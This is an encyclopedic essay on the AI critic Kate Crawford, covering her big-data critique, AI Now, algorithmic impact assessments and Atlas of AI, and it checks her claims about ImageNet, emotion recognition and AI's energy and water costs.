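# Kate Crawford: Microsoft Research, Atlas of AI and the critique of AI power

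## From big data to the AI Now Institute, 2012 to 2021

Kate Crawford (born 1974) is an Australian scholar who studies the social and political effects of artificial intelligence. Her best-known book, *Atlas of AI* (2021), treats AI as an extractive industry that takes minerals, energy, labour and data while others bear much of the harm. Crawford holds that people should judge AI by what it takes and who gains power from it, and that talk of superintelligence and human extinction hides both. She works in the industry herself, as a senior principal researcher at Microsoft Research in New York. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's biography *Kate Crawford*, she is also a research professor at the University of Southern California's Annenberg school, holds a visiting chair in AI and justice at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris, and leads the Knowing Machines Project.

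Crawford's job at Microsoft is mainly research, with some advising. In a 2018 Microsoft Research podcast, she described FATE (fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics), a four-person group she had founded with Hanna Wallach and Fernando Diaz. The group was then entering its third year. Its members did research and answered questions from Microsoft's product teams, for instance when a team feared that a system would produce discriminatory results. They also spoke to bodies such as the European Commission and the United Nations.

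Some terms recur in arguments about Crawford's work. A training set is the images, text or other data from which an AI model learns. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, though definitions vary. Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction.

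### The argument about big data

Crawford's criticism of AI grew out of an earlier argument about "big data", the practice of combining very large data sets and searching them for patterns. In 2008 Chris Anderson, then editor of *Wired*, wrote that with enough data "the numbers speak for themselves". Crawford and danah boyd, who spells her name in lower case and was also at Microsoft Research, disputed this in *Critical Questions for Big Data* (boyd and Crawford, 2012). Their definition of big data included computing power, analysis and a "mythology", the widespread belief that large data sets yield a higher form of knowledge.

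They argue that data analysis isn't neutral. Before it begins, someone has to decide which attributes to count and which to ignore, and that decision is already an interpretation. Explaining what the resulting pattern means also requires interpretation.

They use Twitter, which researchers liked because its data were easy to get, to argue that big datasets aren't necessarily complete. Twitter users are a particular subset of people, and accounts don't correspond exactly to users, since some people run several, some share one, and some accounts are automated. Twitter had disclosed that 40 percent of active users signed in just to listen, so even a full record of tweets would miss much of what users were doing. Few researchers had the full record, and most worked from a stream of roughly ten percent or one percent of public tweets without knowing how Twitter picked them. If the company had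 also removed spam or pornography, a count of popular topics would be wrong no matter how many tweets it included.

The article presents no new experiment, and its Twitter example would have held few surprises for survey statisticians. Its argument is about drawing conclusions about people from a sample. It gives no reason to expect that models would stop improving as their training sets grew, and they kept improving. The article's lasting point was about power. boyd and Crawford observed that the companies holding the data decide who may study it, which splits scholars into the "Big Data rich" and the "Big Data poor" and leaves the second group unable to check the work of the first.

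### Harms of allocation and harms of representation

In December 2017 Crawford presented the argument to people who build machine learning systems, in the opening keynote at NIPS, the field's largest conference. The lecture, "The Trouble with Bias", drew on research with Solon Barocas, Aaron Shapiro and Wallach. They had reviewed computer science papers on bias and found that the field mostly studied one type of harm, the loss of money or an opportunity.

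In a lecture quoted in Gizmodo's *AI Professor Details Real-World Dangers of Algorithm Bias*, Crawford said a harm of allocation occurs "when a system allocates or withholds a certain opportunity or resource". Her hypothetical example was a bank whose software keeps refusing mortgages to women. A harm of representation occurs when a system reinforces the subordination of a group, whether or not it denies anyone a resource or opportunity. Google Photos did this when it labelled black people as "gorillas".

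Harms of allocation and harms of representation call for different kinds of evidence. A refused loan is a single decision at a known time, so an auditor can count refusals. Harms of representation affect attitudes slowly and are hard to formalise. According to Packt Hub's notes on the lecture, Crawford considered them the root of allocative harms. She illustrated this with a 2013 paper in which Latanya Sweeney found that searches for black-sounding names brought up advertisements for criminal background checks. An employer who looks up an applicant might see such an advertisement and turn the applicant down. This is a plausible way for one harm to lead to the other, but nobody had measured how many people lost jobs because of it.

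Crawford was sceptical of technical fixes for bias. After Google rebalanced its image results for "CEO", which had shown almost only men, she asked who decides what counts as neutral. A few weeks later, she said on the Microsoft Research podcast that there is "no quick technical fix to bias". Some of her own examples support this better than others. Labeled Faces in the Wild, a training set for face recognition, was about 79 percent male and 84 percent white, and engineers can correct much of this imbalance by adding more women and people who aren't white. Crime records are harder to correct. If police stop and arrest black people more often, the records overstate their share of crime, and collecting more of the same records won't help.

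### A symposium becomes an institute

On 7 July 2016, Crawford and Meredith Whittaker, the founder of Google's Open Research group, chaired a symposium in New York called AI Now. New York University's Information Law Institute and the Obama White House hosted it jointly (NYU Law, *NYU’s Information Law Institute and White House jointly present symposium*, 2016). According to the AI Now Institute, about 100 experts met privately for a day before a free public programme in the evening. The symposium covered inequality, labour, health care and ethics over the next five to ten years. Crawford told the audience that the underlying question was who would benefit from AI systems, who would decide how they work and who would face the risks.

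The report that followed was 25 pages long. According to Boing Boing (2016), its recommendations included giving marginalised people a part in overseeing AI and amending two American laws, on computer misuse and on copyright, so that neither would block independent audits. Participants had also said that only a few large organisations could afford to build AI systems.

A year later, Crawford and Whittaker no longer had a federal partner. In their opening talk at the second symposium, printed in the AI Now Institute's *AI Now 2017 Symposium* (2017), they said that White House work on AI policy had stalled under President Trump. They announced their own research institute, with the American Civil Liberties Union as its first partner. It opened at New York University on 15 November 2017, backed by six of the university's schools, according to NYU Tandon's *New Artificial Intelligence Research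 Institute Launches*.

Its first large demand had come out the month before. The *AI Now 2017 Report* (Campolo, Sanfilippo and colleagues, 2017), whose authors included Crawford and Whittaker, made ten recommendations. The first was that agencies responsible for criminal justice, health care, welfare and education should stop using "black box" systems, meaning ones that outsiders cannot examine. The institute's press release called for them to do so immediately. The recommendation is milder than it sounds, because it requires at minimum that such systems be open to public auditing, testing and review. An agency could in principle keep its software by opening it to these checks. The report also recommended that companies test systems for bias before release and monitor them afterwards, keep records of where training sets came from, and hire experts from outside computer science and give them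 power over decisions.

### The algorithmic impact assessment

A demand for review needs a procedure, and AI Now published one in April 2018. Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, again with Crawford and Whittaker among them, took their model from American environmental law, under which a federal agency must study the effects of a project before going ahead. A public agency that wanted an automated decision system would go through these steps:

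1. It publishes its definition of "automated decision system". Too broad a definition would catch the spell-checker in a word processor, and too narrow a one would miss the software that assigns children to schools.
2. It discloses each system it has or plans to get, with the purpose, reach, rules of use and timetable.
3. It assesses the system itself for inaccuracy, bias and harm to particular communities, including harms of representation, and says how it will deal with them.
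4. It sets out how outside researchers will get access once the system is running, for example within six months.
5. It takes comments from the public.
6. People who think the agency hid a system or assessed it badly can challenge it before an oversight body or in court, and can stop the system from going into use.
7. It repeats the assessment on a schedule, perhaps every two years.

The agency has to complete the first four steps in that order before it commits itself. The steps apply however the agency gets the software, a requirement written with a case from New Orleans in mind. The data company Palantir gave the police there its analytics platform free of charge, which made the arrangement less visible to the city council. After journalists exposed the arrangement, the city let the contract lapse. Vendors would have to waive trade secrecy over information about testing and performance.

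Reisman and colleagues acknowledged weaknesses in the proposal. Agencies could treat the assessment as a formality. Outside auditing could become an unpaid burden on researchers and the communities they work with, while in-house auditors might come to share their clients' interests, so they suggested funding an independent oversight body. Officials are also poor at foreseeing harm to people unlike themselves. In Corpus Christi, Texas, an environmental assessment failed to anticipate that a highway would further isolate a historically black neighbourhood, and the residents won a settlement of several million dollars. The sixth of the seven steps, a right of challenge, seems to matter most, because without it the agency would be judging its own work.

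Governments adopted part of this. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* (2021) reports that Canada requires agencies that use algorithms to complete a checklist-style algorithmic impact assessment. A checklist corresponds to the third step, the one most prone to box-ticking. AI Now shares credit for the idea with the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, who proposed "algorithmic impact statements" for predictive policing in 2017. Some American local governments had acted before either of them. Seattle was already publishing a list of its surveillance technologies, and Santa Clara County had required its elected board to approve new ones since 2016.

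### Money and independence

The MacArthur Foundation supported the 2017 report, according to the AI Now Institute's press release (2017). InfluenceWatch's *AI Now Institute*, a profile from a conservative research group, adds the Omidyar Network, the Open Society Foundations and the Ford Foundation, though it also misdates the institute's founding by ten years. The institute now says that it is funded by foundations, takes no money from corporate donors and has been an independent organisation since mid-2022. This does not establish whether companies gave money during its university years. Companies did pay salaries, as the 2017 report lists Crawford under Microsoft Research and Whittaker under Google.

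Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West now run AI Now as co-executive directors, and Whittaker is its chief advisor. AI Now does not list Crawford, its former director of research, among its staff, fellows and advisors, and the date of her departure is unclear. Whatever the date, the work AI Now has published under Kak and Myers West is theirs, and it is often more directly political than the early reports. In October 2026, AI Now and another group, More Perfect Union, hosted a "People's AI Assembly" at which the mayor of New York, Zohran Mamdani, spoke, according to the AI Now Institute's *Press* page.

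One criticism of corporate involvement in AI ethics also applies to Crawford. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared large technology companies with the tobacco industry. They argued that both funded academic research to look responsible, to influence what universities do and which questions scientists ask, and to find academics whose views were useful to them. None of this requires anyone to falsify results. Crawford had made a similar point in 2012, when she and boyd wrote that researchers who depend on a company's data are less likely to choose questions that might endanger their access.

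Her defenders can cite what she said and wrote while Microsoft employed her as evidence that the company did not tightly control her. The 2012 article attacks corporate control of data. In 2018 she said on Microsoft's own podcast that an image search for "CEO" on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, or on Google returned mostly white men in suits, and that the first woman to appear was often a Barbie doll. *Atlas of AI* is a book-length attack on the industry Microsoft belongs to.

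I would expect a censored researcher's record to look different, but the Abdallas' objection is mostly about something other than censorship.

The objection concerns reputation and the choice of subject. The point about reputation has some support, since Microsoft's *Recap* (2016) declared the company "pleased and honored" to have Crawford "represent Microsoft" at the symposium from which AI Now grew. On the choice of subject, the 2017 symposium talk used Palantir, Axon, Uber and Amazon as examples and mentioned no Microsoft product. One talk proves little, and the remark about Bing points the other way. But outsiders cannot see which projects Crawford considered and dropped, if any, so a list of publications cannot settle that part of the objection.

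## Atlas of AI and the studies behind it, 2018 to 2021

In 2012 boyd and Crawford asked who controls data. In *Atlas of AI*, Crawford (2021) turned to what AI is made of and argued that it is an extractive industry. She makes the argument partly through a travelogue, in which she drives to a lithium mine, tours an Amazon warehouse and stands in a room with almost five hundred human skulls.

The best-known line in *Atlas of AI* is that AI is "neither artificial nor intelligent". Crawford uses "not artificial" to mean that AI is material. She told MIT Technology Review in 2021 that it comes from the Earth's crust, from human bodies at work, and from what people make, say and photograph every day. She uses "not intelligent" to mean that AI systems are not autonomous or rational, and can't discern anything until someone trains them on large data sets or gives them rules and rewards.

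The first half is a play on words. "Artificial" normally means made by people, and something people make from lithium and labour is still artificial. The line is true as a reminder that software needs mines and power stations, and few engineers would deny that.

The second half of the slogan is weaker. People need years of training too, so needing it doesn't show a lack of intelligence. Crawford's illustration is Clever Hans, a German horse that became famous around 1904 for tapping out answers to sums. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was responding to small changes in the questioner's posture and face. When the questioner didn't know the answer, Hans rarely got it right. The story is a good warning about models that learn the wrong cue, but it doesn't fit AlphaGo Zero, a program Crawford discusses in her conclusion. AlphaGo Zero taught itself the board game Go and won with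 moves that are uncommon in human games, so nobody could have been signalling the answer. Crawford calls this "statistical analysis at scale". That may be how the program wins, but it doesn't settle whether the program is intelligent. The argument about power doesn't need this half of the slogan, since an intelligent machine could serve its owners at least as well as an unintelligent one.

### From an Amazon Echo to a lithium mine

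Crawford developed her method in "Anatomy of an AI System" (2018), a project with Vladan Joler, who later designed the cover of *Atlas of AI*. They traced a single Amazon Echo, a voice-controlled speaker, from mining to disposal. According to the Computer History Museum's *Mining More Than Data*, they found that the device draws on minerals, human labour and data throughout its life in ways most buyers never see, and that it ends up in an electronic waste dump in a place like Ghana or Pakistan. Following one object let them cover mining and privacy, which different specialists normally study, in the same account.

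The first chapter of *Atlas of AI* extends the method from an object to places. Crawford drives to Silver Peak, Nevada, a town of about 125 people beside an underground lake of lithium brine. She calls it "a place where the stuff of AI is made". The chemical company Albemarle pumps the brine into open ponds, where the water evaporates. When Crawford wrote, this was the only working lithium mine in the United States, and the most optimistic estimate was that it would last another forty years.

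Crawford's own figures make that hard to accept. A Tesla Model S needs about 138 pounds of lithium for its battery, while a smartphone needs about three-tenths of an ounce, so one car uses as much as about 7,360 phones. Phones also have uses besides AI. If AI accounts for a tenth of a phone's use, it takes about 73,600 phones for AI's share of the lithium to equal one car's. Crawford also reports that Tesla alone used about half the world's lithium hydroxide, a compound that battery makers buy. These figures suggest that Silver Peak's lithium has mostly to do with electric cars.

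The best reply, on the page after the Tesla figures, is that the data centres where AI models train and run use lithium-ion batteries for backup power. This links the mine directly to AI. But Crawford doesn't say how much lithium those batteries contain, so readers can't tell whether AI accounts for a tenth of the mine's output or a thousandth.

Crawford could also appeal to her definition of AI as a "massive industrial formation that includes politics, labor, culture, and capital", which might well include Tesla. But an electric car needs its battery whether or not it can steer itself, so the mine would then belong to AI only by definition, and she would not have needed to visit Nevada to establish that.

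Other examples in the chapter are stronger. AI runs on semiconductors, which contain tin. Much of Indonesia's tin comes from the islands of Bangka and Belitung, where unofficial miners dive from makeshift pontoons and suck ore off the seabed through tubes. Middlemen mix their tin with tin from authorised mines before selling it on. Intel, which has more than sixteen thousand suppliers, needed over four years to get a basic understanding of its own supply chain. All electronics contribute to these harms, so AI's share remains unclear, but the examples do support Crawford's claim that the industry keeps its harms out of sight. Electricity is a stronger example still, because a data centre's consumption is metered.

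The chapter also makes an arithmetic error in its account of undersea telegraph cables. To show that technology's environmental damage is not new, Crawford describes how Victorian engineers insulated the cables with latex from a Southeast Asian tree and nearly wiped the tree out. She writes that a mature tree gave about eleven ounces of latex, that the first transatlantic cable took about 250 tons, and that a single ton required around 900,000 trees. At eleven ounces a tree, a ton takes about 3,000 trees, so the book overstates the toll per ton roughly three-hundredfold. The larger number looks like the total for the whole cable. The error doesn't undermine her historical point, since the trees were still destroyed.

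### ImageNet's labels for people

The chapter on classification has stronger evidence behind it. ImageNet, which appeared in 2009, became one of the most influential training sets in computer vision. Its makers took their categories from WordNet, a database of English words that Princeton researchers had begun in 1985, and kept only the nouns. They gathered pictures from search engines such as Google, then paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to sort the pictures at fifty a minute. This is an early example of data work, the paid labour of labelling, checking and moderating the material that AI systems use.

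ImageNet had 21,841 categories, and 2,832 of them were for people. Taking categories from a dictionary works well enough for apples, but many nouns for people describe things that no photograph can show. ImageNet had categories for debtors and colour-blind people, and it had separate categories for assistant professors and associate professors. It also had slurs and insults. One picture of a woman lying on a beach towel was labelled "kleptomaniac", and one of a teenager in a sports jersey was labelled "loser".

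Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen published the essay "Excavating AI" online in 2019. That year Paglen also led work on a companion website, ImageNet Roulette, which went viral. Visitors could upload a photograph and see how a model trained on ImageNet's person categories labeled them.

The website showed what a model learns from those labels, which most people had never seen. It did not show that any commercial product was calling people kleptomaniacs, because Paglen's team had set up the model for the demonstration. Crawford herself writes that researchers typically used ImageNet to recognise objects and rarely discussed the person categories.

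Soon after ImageNet Roulette, ImageNet's makers published a paper on the dataset's offensive person categories. They had already removed some in 2009. This time they asked twelve graduate students to flag any that were offensive in themselves, such as slurs, or that could offend when misapplied, such as labels for religion or sexual orientation. They removed 1,593 of the 2,832 person categories, about 56 percent, and 600,040 images. That left 1,239 categories and around half a million images, which they "temporarily deemed safe". The timing suggests that ImageNet Roulette made them act sooner, though it doesn't prove it.

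Crawford thinks deleting labels from ImageNet misses the point, because strangers are still sorting people into types using photographs those people never offered. She is right about consent, since deleting the word "loser" does nothing for someone whose holiday picture stays in the collection. Her further claim, that ImageNet has no neutral categories, is harder to use, because anyone can check a label like "basketball player" against a picture of someone playing, but no picture can confirm that someone is a loser. Keeping only the labels a photograph could show would have removed "debtor" along with the insults and kept "basketball player". Crawford questions the whole practice and gives little guidance on which labels a careful engineer could keep.

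### Michael Lyons's critique

Michael Lyons, a professor at Ritsumeikan University in Japan, applied Crawford and Paglen's argument about consent to their own work. Lyons has a stake in the dispute because "Excavating AI" uses JAFFE as a main example. JAFFE is a set of photographs of Japanese women posing facial expressions, which Lyons created with Miyuki Kamachi and Jiro Gyoba.

The women had agreed to the use of their pictures in non-commercial scientific research. *Excavating "Excavating AI"* (Lyons, 2020) recounts that Crawford and Paglen displayed the pictures without asking the women, first in a ticketed exhibition called "Training Humans" at the Fondazione Prada in Milan and again at a fashion event in a Paris restaurant. Visitors' photographs of the displays spread across social media, and Getty Images offered one for sale that clearly showed a woman's face, until Lyons persuaded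 the agency to take it down. A JAFFE face was also the icon for the essay's web page, and it appeared without the woman's consent in Crawford's tweet about training sets built without consent.

Lyons also disputes the essay's facts. Crawford and Paglen wrote that JAFFE was meant to help machine-learning systems recognise emotions. According to Lyons, the team made it in 1996 to test a model of how people perceive faces, and trained no algorithm in the accompanying paper. JAFFE later became a training set, first in a project that Lyons joined. Crawford and Paglen also attributed to its makers the belief that a face reveals a person's true emotional state, but the makers had described the pictures only as posed expressions.

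Before Lyons's essay appeared, Crawford had told an interviewer that people who saw their own face in the exhibition could have it removed, and the Fondazione Prada had written to Lyons that the exhibition counted as non-commercial scientific research. Neither defence is convincing. A woman in Japan can't object to a display in Milan that she hasn't heard of, and few people would call a ticketed art show scientific research. Lyons wrote in 2020 that Crawford and Paglen had yet to acknowledge the errors, and Lyons (2021) repeated the charges in *"Excavating AI" Re-excavated*. It is unclear whether Crawford or Paglen has responded since.

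The consent objection succeeds, and it is embarrassing for two people who had themselves complained about a lack of consent. The factual objection undermines the essay's account of JAFFE but not its case against ImageNet. ImageNet's makers did take their pictures from the web, and Lyons, who sympathises with the essay's aims, agrees that some of the labels were demeaning.

### Reading emotions from faces

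JAFFE belongs to the field of affect recognition, the attempt to detect emotions from a face, which Crawford attacks in another chapter. Her article for a wider audience in *The Atlantic*, *Artificial Intelligence Is Misreading Human Emotion* (Crawford, 2021), traces the idea to the American psychologist Paul Ekman, who set out in the 1960s to show that a few emotions look the same everywhere.

In Ekman's early studies, the researchers chose photographs of posed expressions that they thought showed a pure emotion. They showed the photographs to people in Chile, Argentina, Brazil, Japan and the United States, who had to choose one of six labels: fear, surprise, anger, happiness, sadness or disgust. The researchers then measured how often these choices matched their own. In 1967 Ekman took the test to the Fore people of Papua New Guinea, who had seen little Western media, but that first attempt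 failed because of translation problems.

A short list steers people towards the expected answer, and someone who sees none of the six emotions must still choose one. The poses are a bigger problem, because the people in the pictures were not feeling the emotions, and agreement about the labels shows only that viewers share an idea of what anger looks like. Software that supposedly detects anger depends on what angry people's faces do, which this agreement doesn't show.

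In 2019 the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues reviewed the research on whether facial expressions reveal emotions. They concluded that it is "not possible to confidently infer happiness from a smile", or anger from a scowl. Barrett has said that companies can detect a scowl, but that this is not the same as detecting anger.

Lyons considers Crawford and Paglen unfair to Ekman. Ekman ran a survey with James Russell, a longstanding opponent, and most emotion researchers who took part accepted some of Ekman's main views. This is a reasonable correction, but it doesn't show that the software works. Even if people everywhere recognise a posed scowl, a camera could still be unable to tell who is angry. Ekman has written to technology companies asking for evidence that their products work, and according to Crawford none replied.

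Companies and governments had gone ahead anyway. HireVue, whose clients included Unilever and Goldman Sachs, launched a system in 2014 that analysed the faces of job applicants in video interviews. It dropped facial analysis in 2021 after criticism, but kept analysing tone of voice. The US Transportation Security Administration spent $900 million on a programme that watched air travellers for 94 supposed signs of stress, fear or deception, with no clear successes. Errors can also affect some groups more than others. The Atlantic's *The Rise of Emotional Surveillance* describes a 2018 study in which Lauren Rhue ran photographs of professional basketball players through emotion-recognition software. The software rated black players as angrier than their white teammates, sometimes even when they were smiling.

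A hiring product that misreads an applicant's face repeats the mistake at every firm that buys it. Human interviewers misread faces too, but they make different mistakes, so an applicant who fails with one may succeed with the next.

The European Union has since written much of this case into law. Since 2 February 2025, its AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety purposes. The ban covers inferences from biometric data such as a face or a voice, so it doesn't apply to software that judges the mood of a written message. It also doesn't apply to software that detects tiredness or pain, which the Act treats as physical states. Software may also detect that someone is smiling if it doesn't infer an emotion from the smile, a rule close to Barrett's distinction. The Act's preamble cites doubts about the science, including how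 much expressions vary between cultures and situations.

Elsewhere, including in policing and border control, the Act regulates emotion recognition as a high-risk use but doesn't ban it. That is odd if the worry is that the science doesn't work, because a scowl is no better evidence of anger at a border than in an office.

### The other chapters and the reception

Crawford covers more ground in the remaining chapters and argues less about any one case. In the chapter on labour, she describes Amazon warehouse workers who must meet a packing quota known as "the rate", and pieceworkers whose data work makes AI systems seem cleverer than they are. Much more evidence about this data work has appeared since. The chapter on data is about developers who treat personal photographs and messages as free raw material. For the chapter on the state, she read the documents Edward Snowden leaked from the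 US National Security Agency, and argues that police and welfare offices now use methods that began in intelligence work.

In the conclusion, on power, Crawford introduces "enchanted determinism", a term she coined with the historian Alexander Campolo for treating AI as both magical and certain. She argues that this view shields AI's makers from responsibility, and she finds it in both utopian and dystopian accounts of AI. She rejects democratising AI, which she compares to democratising weapons manufacture for the sake of peace, and would rather people refuse AI where it does harm. In a coda on space, she visits the Texas launch site of Jeff Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, and argues that billionaires want to extend extraction beyond the Earth.

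Reviewers mostly liked the book, and the *Financial Times* and *New Scientist* put it on their lists of the year's best. The reviewer in Wharton Magazine's *A Critical Examination of Artificial Intelligence* had expected another book about how AI will transform industries and was delighted to be wrong. Turning Point's *Mapping the Planetary Costs of AI* (2024) praises the parallel between California's gold rush and today's technology industry. It is generous to the lithium argument in accepting Silver Peak as the place where AI "becomes evidently material".

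The computer scientist Virginia Dignum agrees with much of the book. In *Relational Artificial Intelligence*, Dignum (2022) credits Crawford with exposing the hidden side of AI's success, but writes that AI is "not only artificial", which is easier to defend than the book's slogan that it is "not artificial". She also insists that AI's potential to do good "cannot be dismissed". She took part in a study of the United Nations' development goals which found that AI could help with 134 of their targets and hinder 59. *Atlas of AI* makes no comparable attempt to weigh benefits against harms, so even a reader who accepts nearly everything Crawford reports about mines, warehouses and training sets cannot tell from the book whether a particular use of AI does more good than harm.

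## Energy, water and labour in the generative AI boom, 2022 to 2026

*Atlas of AI* came out in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In February 2024 Crawford applied its argument to chatbots and image generators in an article for *Nature*. Her main complaint was secrecy, and The Decoder headlined its report *Generative AI's environmental costs are "closely guarded corporate secrets," scientist criticizes*. Outsiders had to piece the costs together from research estimates, thin company reports and local government data. Crawford wanted more efficient models and better-designed data centres now, rather than waiting for nuclear fusion, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman had proposed. She also hoped Congress would pass a bill under which a federal agency would develop standards for measuring AI's environmental impact. Companies would report voluntarily, which is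 a mild remedy given that, by her own account, they have little incentive to disclose anything.

Crawford was right that AI companies are secretive about their models' environmental impact. In *Misinformation by Omission* (2025), Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues checked 754 notable AI models from 2010 to early 2025. The share whose developers published energy or emissions figures peaked at 10 percent in 2022 and fell after ChatGPT appeared. In May 2025, models with no environmental disclosure handled 84 percent of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models.

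Crawford had meanwhile returned to making diagrams with Vladan Joler. Their Amazon Echo project followed one device across the planet, and their mural *Calculating Empires* (Crawford and Joler, 2023) follows technology and power through five centuries. Time runs up the wall from the 1500s, and systems such as submarine cables, prisons and borders appear side by side under the themes of communication, computation, classification and control. The mural is 24 metres long and won a Silver Lion at the 2025 Venice Architecture Biennale. Crawford told Adonais (2025), in *From Cartography to Code*, that its complexity is deliberate because people are losing the ability to deal with complicated things. Its makers call it partial and subjective, and it is hard to use as evidence because a diagram can place a colonial survey near a modern border database without its makers having to take a view on whether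 the first led to the second.

*Eating the Future* (Crawford, 2025) is an essay about "slop", the cheap AI-generated media that now fills social networks, such as a fake picture of a downed American fighter jet that circulated in June 2025. Crawford describes generative AI as a metabolism in which models ingest human writing and pictures, digest them with huge amounts of energy and water, and excrete slop, which goes into the next training set.

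Crawford draws on an idea from Karl Marx that later writers called the "metabolic rift". Human and animal waste had fertilised the soil on farms, but when people moved to cities, it piled up there as pollution while the fields lost their nutrients. Crawford sees a new rift on the web, where chatbots answer questions using other people's work and so take away the readers whose visits paid for it.

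Crawford is careless with some of the essay's numbers. She writes that Public Domain 12M, a public collection of captioned images, has more than 12.4 billion pictures, but it has 12.4 million, as its name suggests.

### The five cars

Kharbach (2025), in *The Hidden Ecological Cost of AI*, summarises *Atlas of AI* as saying that a single language model can emit over 660,000 pounds of carbon dioxide, as much as five cars over their lifetimes. The original estimate, by Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, was 626,155 pounds, or 284 tonnes. Somebody probably rounded this up to 300 tonnes, which is about 661,000 pounds.

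The rounding hardly matters, but the 626,155 pounds were for a neural architecture search, in which a program tries many designs to find a good one, rather than for training a model. The same table lists 192 pounds for training one large Transformer, the design the search was meant to improve, and 1,438 for BERT, a Google language model.

Strubell and colleagues estimated the search's energy use from the power they measured chips drawing while training a Transformer. They multiplied that power by the hours the search would have needed on those chips, and by 1.58 to account for cooling and other overheads. The result was 656,347 kilowatt-hours, which they converted to carbon dioxide emissions at the US average of 0.954 pounds per kilowatt-hour.

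In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues could check how the search was run, because most of them worked at Google, where it took place. Google's researchers had run it on a small stand-in task and scaled up only the best models, whereas the 2019 estimate assumed full-size training throughout. This made the estimate 18.7 times too high for an average organisation and 88 times too high for Google's efficient data centre, where the search emitted 3.2 tonnes, about an eighteenth of one car's lifetime emissions. Google had an obvious interest in a smaller number, but Emma Strubell made suggestions on the paper and also co-wrote *Misinformation by Omission*, which calls the general use of "five cars" misleading.

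The correction appeared in the same month as Crawford's book, so she could not have known about it, but the 192-pound figure was already available.

The figure soon became too low for leading models, though. Patterson and colleagues put the training of GPT-3 (2020) at 552 tonnes, equivalent to nearly ten cars. Meta reported 11,390 tonnes for its Llama 3 family, or about 200 cars. Even these figures can leave out the experiments that come before the final run. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025) reports that, for its own models, these experiments added about half as much again.

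The emissions of two hundred cars are still not very much for models that a company offers to the whole world. They equal those of about 63 round trips by a passenger jet between San Francisco and New York. Most of AI's energy is used to run models rather than train them, and Patterson and colleagues cite industry estimates of 80 to 90 percent.

### As much electricity as Japan

In *Eating the Future*, Crawford cites the International Energy Agency (IEA) for the claim that by 2030 AI will use as much electricity as Japan does today. The IEA's April 2025 projection covered all data centres, which also stream films, store photographs and run payrolls. The agency expected their consumption to rise from about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 to about 945 in 2030, slightly more than Japan's current use.

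According to *The carbon and water footprints of data centers*, the IEA put AI's share of data-centre electricity at 15 percent in 2024, or about 62 terawatt-hours. Crawford's sentence therefore wrongly attributes the whole data-centre total to AI.

The prediction could still come close to being right. The same article cites research, based on how many AI chips manufacturers could supply, in which AI's power demand might reach 23 gigawatts by the end of 2025. Over a full year, that would be about 200 terawatt-hours, and growth of 36 percent a year from there would take AI alone to Japan's level in 2030. The 23 gigawatts is an estimate of what was possible, and chips do not always run at full power, but 36 percent annual growth is plausible given how the industry has grown since 2022.

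### Ten web searches

Crawford also writes that each generative AI query uses "at least ten times more power" than a traditional web search. Luccioni and colleagues traced this comparison to a 2023 remark by John Hennessy, the chairman of Alphabet, Google's parent company, that an exchange with a language model probably cost ten times as much as a keyword search. Someone then took the figure of 0.3 watt-hours per search from a 2009 Google blog post and multiplied it by ten. The resulting 3 watt-hours became the standard figure for a ChatGPT query, although Hennessy had no connection with OpenAI. Luccioni and colleagues found the 3 watt-hour figure or the tenfold comparison in 53 of the 100 news articles they examined.

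Better figures became available in 2025. In June Altman said that an average ChatGPT query used 0.34 watt-hours, but did not explain how OpenAI had calculated this. In August Google published a measurement of 0.24 watt-hours for the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant, including cooling and idle machines. By these figures, a typical text query uses about as much energy as one search, for which the old figure was 0.3 watt-hours.

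Some queries do use far more energy. Luccioni and colleagues list a large open model, Command-R Plus, at 3,426 watt-hours per thousand queries, so each query uses about as much energy as eleven searches. A median also doesn't show how much energy long prompts or video use. Crawford's tenfold figure fits the heavy cases, but she applied it to every query.

The strain on a power grid depends on total consumption, which is the number of queries multiplied by the energy each one uses. A billion queries a day at 3 watt-hours each would use 3 gigawatt-hours. If the energy per query fell to 0.24 watt-hours while the number of queries rose to 20 billion a day, the total would be 4.8 gigawatt-hours, or 60 percent more, even though each query would use less than a twelfth of the energy it did before. AI agents could plausibly cause such a rise, since one request to an agent can trigger hundreds of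 calls to a model.

Efficiency gains can offset most of the growth in demand for computing. Patterson and colleagues cite a study in which the computing capacity of the world's data centres grew by 550 percent from 2010 while their energy use grew by only 6 percent. Lately, efficiency hasn't kept up. Google's greenhouse gas emissions rose 48 percent between 2019 and 2023, and Davis and Stoneman (2024), in *The Energized Enclosure of AI*, quote the company's warning that AI would make them hard to reduce. So Crawford is right that AI's total demand is growing, and her argument doesn't depend on the faulty figure for a single query.

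Companies are investing as if demand will keep growing. Microsoft planned about $170 billion of capital spending for 2026, Fortune reported that October. *Eating the Future* names Apple, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, but not Microsoft, Crawford's employer. The omission looks less serious because her *Nature* article did report that Microsoft's water use had risen 34 percent in a year.

### Water

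The *Nature* article also cites projections that AI's demand for water could be half the United Kingdom's by 2027. The source appears to be an estimate of 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres a year, which *Greening computed tomography* repeats. That figure is for withdrawal, meaning all the water that data centres and the power stations supplying them take in, including what they later return. Consumption is only the water they lose, mostly through evaporation. The world's data centres consumed about 0.56 billion cubic metres in 2023, for AI and everything else. The Decoder read the projection as consumption, which overstates the water lost by a large factor.

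The water used by data centres looks small next to national totals. *Ten simple rules for effective use of generative AI for code development* cites a projection that data centres in the United States may use up to 32 billion gallons a year by 2028. The US Geological Survey estimated that the country withdrew 322 billion gallons a day in 2015, so the projected annual use is about a tenth of one day's national withdrawals.

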